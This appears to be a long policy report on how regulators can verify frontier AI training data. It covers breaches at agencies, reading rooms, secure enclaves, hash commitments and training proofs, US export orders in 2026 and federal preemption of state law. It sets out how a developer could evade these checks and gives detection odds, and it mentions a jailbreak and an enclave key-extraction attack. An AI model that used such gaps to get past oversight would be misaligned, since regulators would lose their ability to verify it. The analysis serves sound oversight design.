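A drug company often buys ingredients from a supplier that won't reveal how it makes them, yet the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) needs to know. The supplier can send the details straight to the FDA in a drug master file. It gives its customer a letter that authorises the FDA to consult the file, and the customer attaches the letter to its application. The FDA reads the file when it reviews the application, but doesn't approve the file itself. If it finds a problem, it gives the details to the supplier and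 tells the customer only that a problem exists.

Companies that sell training data could use the same system. Suppose Larkfield buys 20,000 reinforcement learning tasks from a supplier called Quillon (also invented), which won't say how it writes them or who else buys them. Quillon could file the full task list and its methods with the regulator and give Larkfield a letter. Evaluators could then check whether the tasks resembled their own test questions or taught dangerous biology. If three other developers bought the same tasks, the regulator would need to examine them only once. Quillon would not learn what share of L5's training its tasks made up.

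The regulator would still need Larkfield's own records, because Larkfield might alter the tasks or use only half of them. Quillon would also have to tell its customers when it changed the tasks, as drug suppliers must when they change an ingredient. The FDA has strong leverage over suppliers because their customers cannot sell a drug without approval. Article 91 of the AI Act applies to developers, so Quillon would probably take part only if Larkfield refused to buy the tasks otherwise.

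### Four break-ins

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) runs EDGAR, the system through which listed companies file their accounts. In 2016 a hacker got past its login controls and took test filings, which companies can send to check that the real ones will go through. Some of these test filings contained genuine, unpublished earnings. SEC (2019) alleged that people traded on them before at least 157 earnings announcements, making at least $4.1 million. One test filing also contained the names, birth dates and social security numbers of two people, according to The Hedge Fund Journal's *SEC Chairman Comments on Cyber Intrusion Review*.

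The SEC detected the EDGAR break-in in 2016 but learned only in August 2017 that it might have led to illegal trading, according to MeriTalk's *SEC Acknowledges Hack Detected in 2016*. The SEC's inspector general later criticised EDGAR's governance, preventive controls and incident handling in *Evaluation of the EDGAR System's Governance and Incident Handling Processes* (2018).

After the breach, the SEC chose to collect less information. It had been about to collect monthly portfolio data from investment funds. Dechert's *SEC Announces Delay in Form N-PORT Filing Requirements* (2017) reports that the funds' trade body had already asked for a delay, warning that a leak would cause "irreparable harm". In *Investment Company Reporting Modernization*, the SEC told large fund groups to keep the data in their own records, where its staff could examine it, for another nine months. In 2019 it replaced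 monthly filings with quarterly ones, due 60 days after the quarter ended, partly because old data does less harm if it leaks, according to Shearman & Sterling's *SEC Modifies Form N-PORT Filing Timeline* (2019).

The European Medicines Agency disclosed a cyberattack in December 2020, while it was reviewing the first Covid-19 vaccines. The intruders took companies' documents about Covid-19 medicines and vaccines. The agency said that the breach was confined to one IT application, but gave few public details of how they got in. Some of the documents appeared online in January 2021, and the agency said that some of these had been altered in ways that could undermine trust in vaccines. Vaccine makers kept filing with the agency, whose review they needed to sell a vaccine across the EU. It recommended BioNTech and Pfizer's vaccine 12 days after it disclosed the attack.

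In January 2024, an intruder broke into a remote-access device at the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), installed a hidden control program and used it several times over two days. The device was in front of CISA's Chemical Security Assessment Tool, which held submissions from 2007 to 2023, including which chemicals a site stored and personal details of people the government had screened for terrorist ties. CISA's *Chemical Security Assessment Tool (CSAT) Ivanti Notification* says that security assessments could also show where a site's protective features were.

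CISA (2024) found no evidence that anyone had copied the data, which the agency had encrypted with keys the intruder could not reach. It still notified organisations representing more than 100,000 people, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Nobody can tell whether the break-in would have made companies share less, because compulsory filing had stopped six months earlier, when Congress let the program's legal authority lapse.

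The breach at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises America's national banks, probably damaged trust the most of the four. An intruder used an administrative account that could open other people's mailboxes. In a letter to bank chiefs, OCC (2025) said that Microsoft had noticed the unusual activity in February 2025. By then the intruder had probably had access to some 148,000 emails for about 21 months. The emails included highly sensitive information about banks' finances, and the OCC blamed the breach on "long-held organizational and structural deficiencies". Banks also worried about their security examinations, according to InvestmentNews' *Banks limit information sharing with regulator after major breach*.

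Bloomberg Law's *JPMorgan, BNY Limit Information Sharing With OCC After Hack* (2025) reported that JPMorgan Chase and BNY had stopped sending the OCC information electronically. Some OCC examiners still expected banks to submit files through the usual channels, according to a letter from SIFMA and three other financial trade groups (SIFMA, 2025). A year later, an outside researcher found a flaw in the portal that banks use to send files. The OCC fixed it the next day, and its logs showed that nobody else had got in.

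A testing institute without legal powers has more to lose from a breach than a regulator does, because developers can stop giving it information. The vaccine makers kept filing because they needed something from their regulator, while the banks could at least change how they shared information. If someone hacked a body that had to approve L5, Larkfield would complain but keep sending files. AISI works by agreement, so Larkfield could stop sending it files after a hack.

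### What four breaches can't show

The breach rate is hard to estimate, partly because agencies don't announce the years in which they kept their secrets. Four known breaches in about ten years would mean a 2% chance per agency each year if 20 agencies held comparable secrets, but only 0.2% if 200 did, and nobody seems to have counted how many do. The true number of breaches is also unknown, since some may have gone undetected. The OCC might have missed its intruder for even longer without Microsoft's warning.

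The theft of a data mixture would be especially hard to detect. The SEC could trace the earnings information stolen from it because the thieves traded on it. If a rival got hold of Larkfield's mixture, the only sign might be that the rival's next model was a little better than expected, and the rival could attribute that to its own experiments.

### Leaks from the developers themselves

Developers and their suppliers have had leaks too. The *New York Times* reported in 2024 that a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and taken details about the design of its technology. OpenAI did not tell the public or the FBI. In 2024 American prosecutors charged a Google engineer, Linwei Ding, with copying more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres. xAI sued a former engineer in 2025, alleging that he had taken its secrets before leaving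 to join OpenAI. Also in 2025, *Business Insider* reported that Scale AI, a supplier, had left confidential project documents for Meta, Google and xAI in online files that anyone with the link could open.

Larkfield's secrets are therefore already at risk before a regulator sees them. Suppose its mixture has a 5% chance of leaking from Larkfield each year and a 1% chance of leaking from the regulator. If those risks are independent, the chance of at least one leak is 5.95%, so the regulator's copy raises the risk by about a fifth. That increase seems acceptable in return for oversight, although the 1% is a guess and a badly run agency could be much more likely to leak. A regulator also holds several developers' files, so one break-in could expose them all.

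Larkfield also has a stronger reason to protect the mixture than an official does. It loses its lead if the mixture leaks, while the official responsible may only have to apologize in writing. The bank groups complain of a similar imbalance. Banks must report a serious computer incident to their regulators within 36 hours, but agencies need only notify companies "as expeditiously as practicable".

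### Safeguards that would have limited the damage

| Safeguard | Where it mattered | What an AI regulator could do |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse secrets it doesn't need | Some companies put real earnings in test filings | Ask for the filter's error rate first, and for the logs only if that looks wrong |
| Delete old files | The chemical-security tool held 16 years of submissions | Delete L5's files once the time for any appeal has passed |
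| Keep files out of email | The OCC's intruder could read attachments | Let officials read files only on an isolated system |
| Keep encryption keys elsewhere | CISA's intruder could not reach the keys | Give each developer's files their own key |
| Watch for unusual access | The OCC's intruder went unnoticed for about 21 months | Send an alert when an account opens a file outside its assigned work |

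Some of these measures have drawbacks. If the AI Office deleted L5's logs too early, it could not defend a fine in court. CISA had never collected contact details for the people it screened, so it had to ask chemical companies to warn them. Delaying collection, as the SEC did, would suit a permanent archive but not an evaluation, because evaluators need to know what is in L5's training data before they test L5.

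Staff are the other weak point, because encryption doesn't stop an official who has read the training data mixture from taking that knowledge to a job at a rival. The AI Office could let two or three people see the full breakdown and give other evaluators only the answers they need, such as whether a biology test was in the training data. A rival might still hire one of those two or three, but Larkfield would know whom to ask about a leak.

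The bank groups want agencies to notify companies within 72 hours of a breach, which seems reasonable. They also want regulators to suspend requests for information after a breach, which would help companies with something to hide. If someone hacked the AI Office a week after it asked for L5's filter logs, a suspension could let Larkfield launch before anyone had read them. The groups' proposal for ordinary times is a better solution. Banks would keep their most sensitive files on their own systems and let examiners read them there, with limits on copying. The AI Office could similarly send its evaluators to Larkfield's offices while it repaired its own network.

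## Checking training information without taking custody of it

If evaluators read Larkfield's filter logs in Larkfield's offices, a hacker who breaks into the regulator's systems will find no logs to steal. Other arrangements reveal even less, because inspectors receive only an answer or a proof and never see most of the files.

| Method | What the inspector learns | Who has to be trusted | What can leak | How mature it is |
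|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading room | Whatever there is time to read | The developer, to show the real files, and the inspectors, to keep quiet | Anything inspectors remember | In use, for example in nuclear inspections |
| Remote queries | Agreed answers, such as one percentage | The developer, to run the query on the real data | The data mixture, after enough queries | Software exists, but no regulator appears to use it on frontier training data |
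| Secure hardware | The output of an agreed program | The chip maker and the computer's host, not to collude | Whatever the program outputs, or everything if the chip's keys leak | Small pilots, on models and not training data |
| Commitments | Whether a file has changed, and the contents of any part the developer opens | Almost nobody | The opened parts | Cheap and well understood |
| Proofs about training | Whether the declared data produced the model | The proof software or, in some designs, only the mathematics | Very little | Tested on models far below the frontier |

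Any of these could add to what Britain's AISI knows. Its researchers receive no information about how developers train the top models, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

### The risks of showing outsiders training data

Hurel and colleagues published their framework for outside access in May 2026 through the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. They drew on 39 experts, mainly through three online workshops in late 2025. The framework rates six types of access, from questioning a model to inspecting the computers it runs on, against seven security risks. Its main table splits the access types into eight and adds "weaponisation", or using a model's abilities to cause real harm, to the risks. A "high" rating means the access is a main route to a harm that would otherwise be much harder to cause.

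| Risk | Rating for access to training data | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Capability reconstruction | High | A rival learns enough to build a similar model |
| Accidental exposure | High | An evaluator leaves files where others can find them |
| Model manipulation | Medium | An attacker works out where to plant harmful data |
| Weaponisation | Medium | An attacker uses knowledge of the data to plan an attack |
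| Credential compromise | Medium | A thief steals the login to the data store |
| Jailbreaks | Low | An attacker finds a way past a privacy safeguard |
| Model theft | None given | |
| Access persistence | None given | |

To stop a rival from reconstructing the model, Hurel and colleagues suggest dividing up the material, approving access only for people who need it, limiting queries to the task and reviewing them for suspicious patterns. Contracts would forbid evaluators from competing with the developer. They also recommend secure hardware, software that blocks leaks, staff training and a duty to report incidents to guard against accidental exposure.

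The Google-backed project left out government regulators, and a regulator could not adopt its list unchanged. Larkfield can ask a private evaluator to sign a non-compete clause, or end its access on a fixed date, but it cannot set such terms for an official who is investigating it. The framework also makes developers alone responsible for the technical controls. If Larkfield builds and runs all of them, it has considerable influence over what an official can check.

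### Reading rooms

In a reading room, inspectors read Larkfield's files on an isolated computer in Larkfield's building and take no copies. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing certain information to only part of an audit team, on site and under a restrictive nondisclosure agreement.

Inspectors can learn more this way than by any other method in the table, because they can follow up whatever looks odd. An inspector who opens the filter logs to check one number may notice that an engineer switched the filter off for a weekend. But the inspectors depend on Larkfield to show them complete and genuine files. Larkfield can also see which files the inspectors open and guess what they suspect.

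The main way information could leak is through an inspector's memory. An inspector could memorise a 20-line table of data shares in an afternoon, but not thousands of reinforcement learning tasks. Brundage and colleagues propose having AI systems summarise or analyse information that is too sensitive to share directly. Someone would still have to check a sample of those summaries against the originals, especially if Larkfield's own model wrote them.

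### Remote queries with limited answers

Inspectors could also stay in their own offices and send Larkfield a program to run on its data. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe a suitable procedure in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, although they used it to test a model. Larkfield would publish a mock dataset with the same structure as the real one but invented contents. Inspectors would write a program that works on the mock data and submit it with rules on what the program may read and output. Larkfield would review the program, run it on the real data and return the answer, perhaps a single percentage. A log would record every step.

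An inspector can combine answers that each reveal little to learn much more. Suppose Larkfield will say only whether a source makes up more or less than a given share of L5's data. An inspector who halves the possible range with each question can find that share to within one percentage point in seven questions. If L5 has 20 sources, the inspector can work out the whole mixture in 140 questions. A limit of 30 questions would prevent this and still allow a useful check.

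Hurel and colleagues also list differential privacy, a technique that adds random noise to answers so that nobody can tell whether a particular record is in the data. This works well for medical records but would protect Larkfield less, because its most valuable secret is the overall proportions of its training data. Noise that hides a single document barely changes the reported share of a source with millions of documents.

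The greater weakness is on the inspector's side, because Larkfield could run the program on a cleaned-up copy of the data or make up the answer.

### Secure hardware

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer that hides its contents even from the computer's owner. A regulator could use one to compare its unpublished biology questions with L5's training data without Larkfield seeing the questions or the regulator seeing the data.

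*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how enclaves work. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip and publishes certificates that let anyone recognise the chip's signature. When an enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything in the enclave's memory. It also calculates and signs a hash of the software inside, a short code that changes if anyone alters the software. Larkfield and the regulator each compare this hash with the one expected from the agreed program. If the hashes are the same, they send in the encrypted data and questions. The program counts the matches, sends the regulator the total and shuts down.

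Both sides have to approve the program first, because a badly written or malicious one could copy the data out. If part of the program is secret, its owner can redact that part, and software can check that the redacted lines use only operations from an agreed list of harmless ones.

#### The pilots so far

OpenMined, a nonprofit that makes software for such arrangements, tried this in 2024 with AISI and Anthropic. GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Anthropic's secret models, and five rows of a biology dataset stood in for AISI's secret tests. The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the files and running the test took 1 minute and 11 seconds, and people spent the rest preparing and approving the computation. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that the pilot did not protect any real secrets.

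In August, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced a second pilot, in which outsiders tested a closed Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, without showing Google their questions. AVERI used unpublished prompts from MLCommons, a benchmarking group, and Singapore's AI safety institute used its own. The setup needed only one Nvidia H100 chip. NIST is also working with OpenMined on evaluations that protect both sides' assets, and plans to use the results in voluntary standards.

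Computing speed is no longer much of an obstacle. Trask and colleagues put the performance loss at under 5%, and *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) found that newer chips can run models in protected mode at almost normal speed after some tuning. Legal agreements and code review cause much longer delays.

#### Trust in the host

In the Gemini pilot, Google owned the model, provided the cloud computers, and signed and verified the report on what software was running. AVERI knew and accepted that it could not inspect all the code that ran Gemini, because some of it was proprietary. Outsiders also couldn't rebuild the operating system from its source code to confirm that it produced the same hash. Trask and colleagues, about half of whom work for Google, disclose these gaps, which matter less in a friendly pilot than they would in an investigation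 of Google.

A regulator could require a host with no stake in the result. The host would still have to be trustworthy, because people with physical access to the chips can attack them. In October 2025 academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD server chips of this kind using less than $1,000 worth of equipment. So neither Larkfield nor the regulator should keep the machine in its own building.

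The pilots tested how models behave, but searching training data might be simpler. If L5 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, the text would be roughly 60 terabytes, and a machine reading a gigabyte a second would finish in about 17 hours. However, the enclave could not verify whether Larkfield had loaded L5's real training data or a copy without the biology forum.

### Commitments and a sample of 300 blocks

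Larkfield can use a cryptographic commitment to show that it has not changed any files since training began. Before training, it calculates a hash of each file and gives the hashes to the regulator. Changing one comma in a file would produce a different hash, but nobody can work backwards from a hash to the file. Larkfield adds some random characters to each file before hashing it, so that a rival who steals the hashes cannot use them to test guesses about what the files contain. When inspectors later see a file in a reading room, or load it into an enclave, they can calculate its hash again and compare it with the one the regulator holds.

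Hashes would also let a regulator delete files sooner. The AI Office could return or delete L5's filter logs, order Larkfield to preserve the originals, and keep the hashes, which would be almost useless to a hacker. If Larkfield challenged a fine two years later, the court could use the hashes to check that the logs Larkfield produced were the ones the AI Office had held.

Inspectors can use commitments to check a huge dataset by opening a small part of it. Suppose Larkfield commits to L5's data in many equal blocks, each with a label that gives its source and subject. An inspector then chooses 300 blocks at random, and Larkfield opens them so that she can compare the contents with the labels. If 1% of all the blocks have false labels, the chance that she finds at least one is:

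1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%

If only 0.1% have false labels, the chance falls to 1 − 0.999^300, or about 26%. She would have to open about 3,000 blocks to get back to 95%.

The result depends on how many blocks she opens and very little on how many Larkfield has, so the blocks can be small. At 1,000 tokens each, or about 750 words, 300 blocks contain about 225,000 words, which one person could read in two or three days. She must choose the blocks after Larkfield has made its commitment, or Larkfield could alter the ones she was going to see.

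This check shows the inspector 300 short texts and also lets them estimate L5's data mixture. If 20% of the opened blocks are computer code, for example, the share of code in the whole dataset is probably between 16% and 25%. Larkfield could reduce this leak by splitting the blocks among several inspectors who don't share their results, or by having a program in an enclave check the simpler labels.

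A random sample of 300 blocks, like China's checks of 4,000 items, would almost certainly miss a rare danger. The inspector would do better to choose some of the 300 from blocks that Larkfield's filter almost removed.

Even if every block she opens has an accurate label, she doesn't know whether Larkfield trained L5 on those blocks. Larkfield could have committed to a clean dataset and trained L5 on another, or secretly added a second one, which auditors would have to rule out at AAL-4.

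### Proofs of what a model learned from

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) formally defines a "Proof-of-Training-Data" as any procedure by which a developer can convince a checker of what data produced a given set of weights. One of its two proposals for making cheating harder is that the developer commits in advance to the seed, the starting value that determines all the random numbers used in training, for instance to shuffle the data. Otherwise, a dishonest developer might search afterwards for random numbers that make a false account fit.

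Their other method relies on a model being temporarily better than usual at predicting text it was just trained on. If Larkfield claims that it trained L5 on a certain block shortly before saving a checkpoint, that checkpoint should predict the block better than it otherwise would. In experiments, these checks caught a wide variety of attacks, including all the known attacks on an earlier type of proof.

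They have since turned out to have large gaps. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) notes that the procedure doesn't work when the developer can't know all the data before training, as in reinforcement learning, now an important part of training frontier models. It also left proving that a model did *not* learn from certain data to future research. The second gap matters more for L5, because Larkfield's main claim is about what it left out. If Larkfield trained L5 on everything it declared plus some virology, the declared blocks would still leave the expected traces.

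#### Recording the training as it happens

Liu and Sharma (2026) try to close this gap for language models in *Training Witnesses*. A developer trains a model through a long series of small updates to its weights, each based on one batch of data. Their software takes short fingerprints of every batch and of the model before and after each update, and adds them to a signed chain that nobody can edit unnoticed. It also repeats a small random sample of the updates to check that each declared batch turns the earlier model into the later one. Each update has to start from the model the previous one produced, so undeclared training in between would break the chain.

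When 1% of updates were repeated, the software almost always detected added, removed and substituted data if there was enough of it to meaningfully poison a model. Choi and colleagues' approach did not reliably detect additions. On a model with about 2 billion parameters, the software increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%.

The chance of detection follows roughly the same formula as in the example of the 300 blocks. If each update has a 1% chance of being checked, a developer that cheats in 300 updates has about a 95% chance of being caught, and one that cheats in ten has about a 10% chance. Ten updates might be all a frontier developer needs to cheat. If each batch contained 10 million tokens, Larkfield could fit several hundred books on virology into ten of them. To catch cheating in ten updates 95% of the time, the software would have to repeat about 26%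 of all updates.

The largest model in the tests had about 2 billion parameters and ran on two chips, while frontier models are growing beyond a trillion. If the 19% slowdown held at that scale, a 90-day training run would take up to 17 days longer, a long delay when the leading model typically stays ahead for seven weeks. The checker also needs the final weights, so the method doesn't cover models that outsiders can only query. That would be less of a problem for the European Commission, which can demand the weights.

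The software is harder to trust because it runs on the developer's own machines. Liu and Sharma scrambled its code to make tampering difficult, and they assume that the developer cannot forge what the code does. That seems reasonable for researchers competing on a public leaderboard, which is one use they have in mind. It is riskier to assume this of Larkfield, which has skilled security engineers and could lose a great deal of money if a regulator held back L5.

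#### Proofs that need no trust in the developer

A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes ZkAudit, a system that applies these proofs to training. The developer commits to its data and weights and proves that training on the data produced the weights. Auditors can then ask further questions, and the developer proves each answer. Larkfield could in principle prove that no block in L5's training data contained the biology test, without opening any block.

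These proofs take so much computing that they are currently of no practical use to a regulator of frontier models. Liu and Sharma cite a system that needs just under a second per update for a model with 10 million parameters. If the time grew in proportion to model size, each update of a trillion-parameter model would take about 28 hours, and a full training run has many thousands of updates. Faster methods and more computers would reduce that time.

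Proving which model gave an answer is easier than proving how a developer trained it. Such a proof could help check, after launch, that the L5 on sale is still the one the evaluators saw. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method in which the developer commits to the weights and to the calculations behind an answer, then reveals the parts the checker asks for. But the method requires the model's architecture to be public, and Anthropic won't show its architecture even to METR's embedded team.

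### Which questions still need a reader

A regulator doesn't need the files if it can state its question precisely in advance. An enclave could count exact copies of the biology test in L5's data and, with a better program, close paraphrases. A hash would show whether Larkfield had edited its filter logs after an accident. The regulator would need only a yes or no to learn whether dual-use text made up less than 1% of the data, provided the two sides had agreed on what counts as dual-use. In each case, a commitment made before training would give the regulator much more reason to believe the answer.

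Finding out how much virology the filter missed is harder. Larkfield's software removed the papers it flagged as dangerous, so similar software would probably miss the ones that got through. A virologist has to read some of what remained and judge, for example, whether a paper about a harmless virus describes a technique that would also work on a deadly one. She also has to judge reinforcement learning tasks that look like ordinary laboratory planning. She could do this in a reading room, so the regulator would not need its own copy of the data.

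Inspectors also need to read training information when they don't yet know what to ask. For example, they wouldn't send Larkfield a query about whether an engineer had switched off a filter for a weekend unless they already suspected it.

If the regulator holds back L5 and Larkfield sues, a judge may want to see more than a number from an enclave. Larkfield's lawyers would challenge the program that produced the number, as they would any other test. But Larkfield could keep the underlying files until the court ordered it to produce them, and the regulator would need only the hashes to show that those files were the right ones.

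## Power over developers in another country or under another level of government

A European inspector can use Larkfield's reading room only if Larkfield lets her in, and if Larkfield is American, the US government may forbid that. This problem was mostly theoretical until 2026, when the US government ordered one company to cut off foreigners' access to two of its models. It later reportedly asked two companies to withhold new models from British testers.

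### The interruptions of 2026

When Anthropic announced Mythos in the spring, AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive it for safety testing, according to The Star. AISI published its findings six days later. In June a minister told the House of Lords that AISI had received both Mythos and Fable, a version with stronger safeguards for public use, before release, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

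On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 went on sale, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for "any foreign national", including its own foreign employees. Anthropic switched off both models for all customers to avoid compliance problems, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. The order was an export control, which governments more often apply to weapons and advanced chips. Officials said a partner company had found a jailbreak that gave Fable the abilities of Mythos. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) identifies the partner as Amazon and reports Anthropic's reply that the jailbreak was simple and that other public models had similar weaknesses.

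The Commerce Department lifted the order on 30 June. Lutnick and Anthropic both announced this, which confirms that the order existed and when it ended. The department reserved the right to bring the controls back, according to The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls*, a report on a minor news site.

American export control orders can explain only part of the EU's delay in testing Mythos. AFP reported in The New Indian Express that the EU took months to test Mythos after the orders, and an unnamed EU official admitted that this could happen again. But the orders lasted only 18 days. The Commission had already held several fruitless meetings with Anthropic before June, and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, received Mythos 5 only in September, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Another reason, according to RUSI, is that developers are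 reluctant to give the AI Office access because it is a regulator.

Britain lost some of its own access in September. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September to approved partners only, and said that only a set of American organisations could use it. ITPro reports that AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, confirmed in a letter to Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons business committee, that AISI did not have the model. The letter does not establish why.

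Later that month Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI their newest models until the US government had tested them. A senior American official told Politico that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out", according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. According to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*, a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, but the White House did not immediately comment. The request is therefore well supported, though nobody has published it. It may not explain the absence of Mythos 5.1, because the reports don't give the date of the request. The American official's description also fits poorly with AISI's testing of GPT-6 Astra before release, unless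 American testers had finished with Astra first.

On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that Washington had reversed the request. Neither the companies nor Trump's representatives had immediately commented, according to the Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The next day Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was evaluating the latest models, including Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express. His official statement is consistent with the *Telegraph*'s account, but he didn't list all the models or say whether Mythos 5.1 was among them. Infosecurity Magazine describes the earlier restriction as a block on all testers outside the United States, which is broader than the restriction described in the other reports.

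AISI thus went at least 41 days without Mythos 5.1, almost as long as a leading model typically keeps its lead. Washington had a reasonable argument for going first, since a few weeks' notice of a dangerous cyber ability would let it repair its own systems before more people learned of the weaknesses. But the June executive order on pre-release testing uses a classified threshold to decide which models it covers, so an allied institute cannot predict which models it will have to wait for. American senators also saw a commercial risk, and warned in the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) that customers who feared sudden cut-offs by a "black-box" process might turn to Chinese models.

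### What a government can use against a foreign company

Lutnick's order worked because Anthropic is an American company and has to obey American law. A foreign government can make the company comply only if it controls something the company wants.

| Lever | What it can compel | Main weakness | If the company withdraws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to a market | Documents, tests and repairs for models on sale there | A small market has little to offer | The government loses its hold, but the model can still do harm from abroad |
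| Fines on worldwide turnover | Payment, or compliance to avoid it | The government has to be able to collect | Fines for past breaches may go unpaid |
| Government purchasing | Whatever the contract requires | It binds only companies that want the contract | The government loses the product |
| Control of computing power | Notice of training, inspections or a halt | A few countries control most of the supply | The company has to find chips elsewhere |
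| Agreements between states | Cooperation from governments that sign | Each government still has to make its own companies comply | The home government can still act |

Suppose a fifth of Larkfield's €10 billion turnover comes from the EU. Leaving would cost it €2 billion a year in sales, while the largest possible fine is €300 million. Larkfield would probably stay and hand over its filter logs. But if its profit on those sales were only €200 million a year, one maximum fine would equal 18 months of EU profit, and a second might persuade it to leave. A country that provided 2% of Larkfield's turnover would have far less influence, because Larkfield would lose few sales by leaving.

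If Larkfield did leave, the Commission would lose most of its ability to demand information about L5. A criminal elsewhere could still use L5 to attack a European hospital, but the hospital's security team could no longer use it to defend against the attack. The Commission would also find it harder to collect old fines, because American courts have traditionally refused to enforce other countries' penalties. If L5's weights were public, people in Europe could keep downloading them.

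Under an American export order, European law could require Larkfield to give evaluators access while American law forbade it. The Commission can fine a developer only for intentional or negligent breaches, and Larkfield would argue that it had no choice. The Commission could still bar L5 from the European market, but threatening to do so would put no pressure on Larkfield if the American order had already removed L5 from that market.

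Politics may limit these powers before the law does. The EU official who spoke to AFP said the bloc might hesitate to use its full powers against American companies because Europe depends on their technology. Britain has even less leverage because it has no law on frontier models, but it can regulate organisations on its own territory. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Narayan plans to amend a cybersecurity bill to cover serious AI incidents and near misses and to reduce AI-driven risk in essential services. The amendment could require a British water company to report an attack by L5, but it probably would not require Larkfield to explain the attack.

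So far, mainly the US government has used its purchasing to put pressure on developers. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons. RUSI argues that a company with that label has little power to refuse "voluntary" access, while one that the government trusts may win contracts. A government can therefore use purchasing to put pressure on a developer well beyond the terms of any one contract, and for reasons unrelated to safety.

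Computing power is a promising means of control because few companies make the equipment. Belfield notes that many steps in producing advanced chips involve only one to three companies, while each item on the main list of controlled nuclear goods has between six and 59 manufacturers. A government that controls chips could refuse them to a developer that hides a large training run. It could do little about models that already exist, though, and Belfield accepts that the approach would be less effective if developers learned to train frontier models with much less computing power or across many sites.

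Some countries want to depend less on foreign developers. Britain is putting £500 million into its own AI companies and £1.1 billion into AI hardware, the minister told the Lords. The spending may support useful companies, but it won't soon replace access to American models. Belfield estimated in 2024 that the largest training run possible by 2030 would require hundreds of billions of dollars of investment.

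### Washington against the states

American states have a similar problem with the federal government. As of early December 2026, no federal statute overrides the laws that California, New York and Illinois have passed on frontier developers. Congress can override state law, but a president cannot repeal it by executive order.

The administration has also tried other ways to limit state AI laws. In December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which set up a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal rules implicitly override state laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. The statement was still a proposal in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC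 Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). EPIC, a privacy group, argues that the FTC has no authority to override state law.

These efforts may have affected state legislation without any court ruling. In February the White House told Utah's Senate majority leader that a bill on frontier developers was "unfixable". The bill had passed a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). In May, Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a weaker one while lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department were pending. But legislators in both states may have had other reasons, and Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law despite the industry's request for a veto.

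The administration's best argument, which it made to Congress in March, is that AI development crosses state lines and affects foreign policy and national security. Illinois cannot see classified intelligence about Chinese hackers and should not decide which foreign institutes may test L5. But the argument is much weaker against the audits and incident reports that the states require, because an auditor doesn't need classified intelligence to check whether Larkfield kept its published promises.

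Companies also object to the cost of following different rules. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, 131 of which became law. It estimates that overriding state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that nearly all of that is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, based on the group's own assumptions. The bill count is a poor measure of the burden on Larkfield because it covers AI bills of every kind. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that CCIA's head, Matt Schruers, also warned that some services might withdraw from states with costly rules. That is more likely for a small company than for a frontier developer, which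 would have to give up all its customers in Illinois to avoid one audit a year.

#### The bill in Congress

In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year ban on state AI laws. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July 2026, is narrower. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and for three years it would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on them in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote Utah's bill, objects that three years is "a lifetime in AI". Under the act, states could still set conditions when they buy AI, protect children and regulate companies that use AI.

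On 19 November Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two sponsors, proposed replacing its bar on state laws with a federal minimum. State laws that protect the public more than the federal law would stay in force, and weaker ones would be overridden. This is easy to apply when the laws differ only in a number. If federal law required incident reports within 72 hours, a state could require them within 24 hours but could not allow 15 days. It is harder to judge whether a state's yearly audit of the whole company protects the public more than a federal audit that is less frequent but examines the model's training. Trahan had not released the full text by 29 November, so it is unclear who would make that judgment. Democrats will control both houses from January, which makes a federal minimum more likely than the original bar, but Trump could veto it.

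#### The Super Intelligence Force

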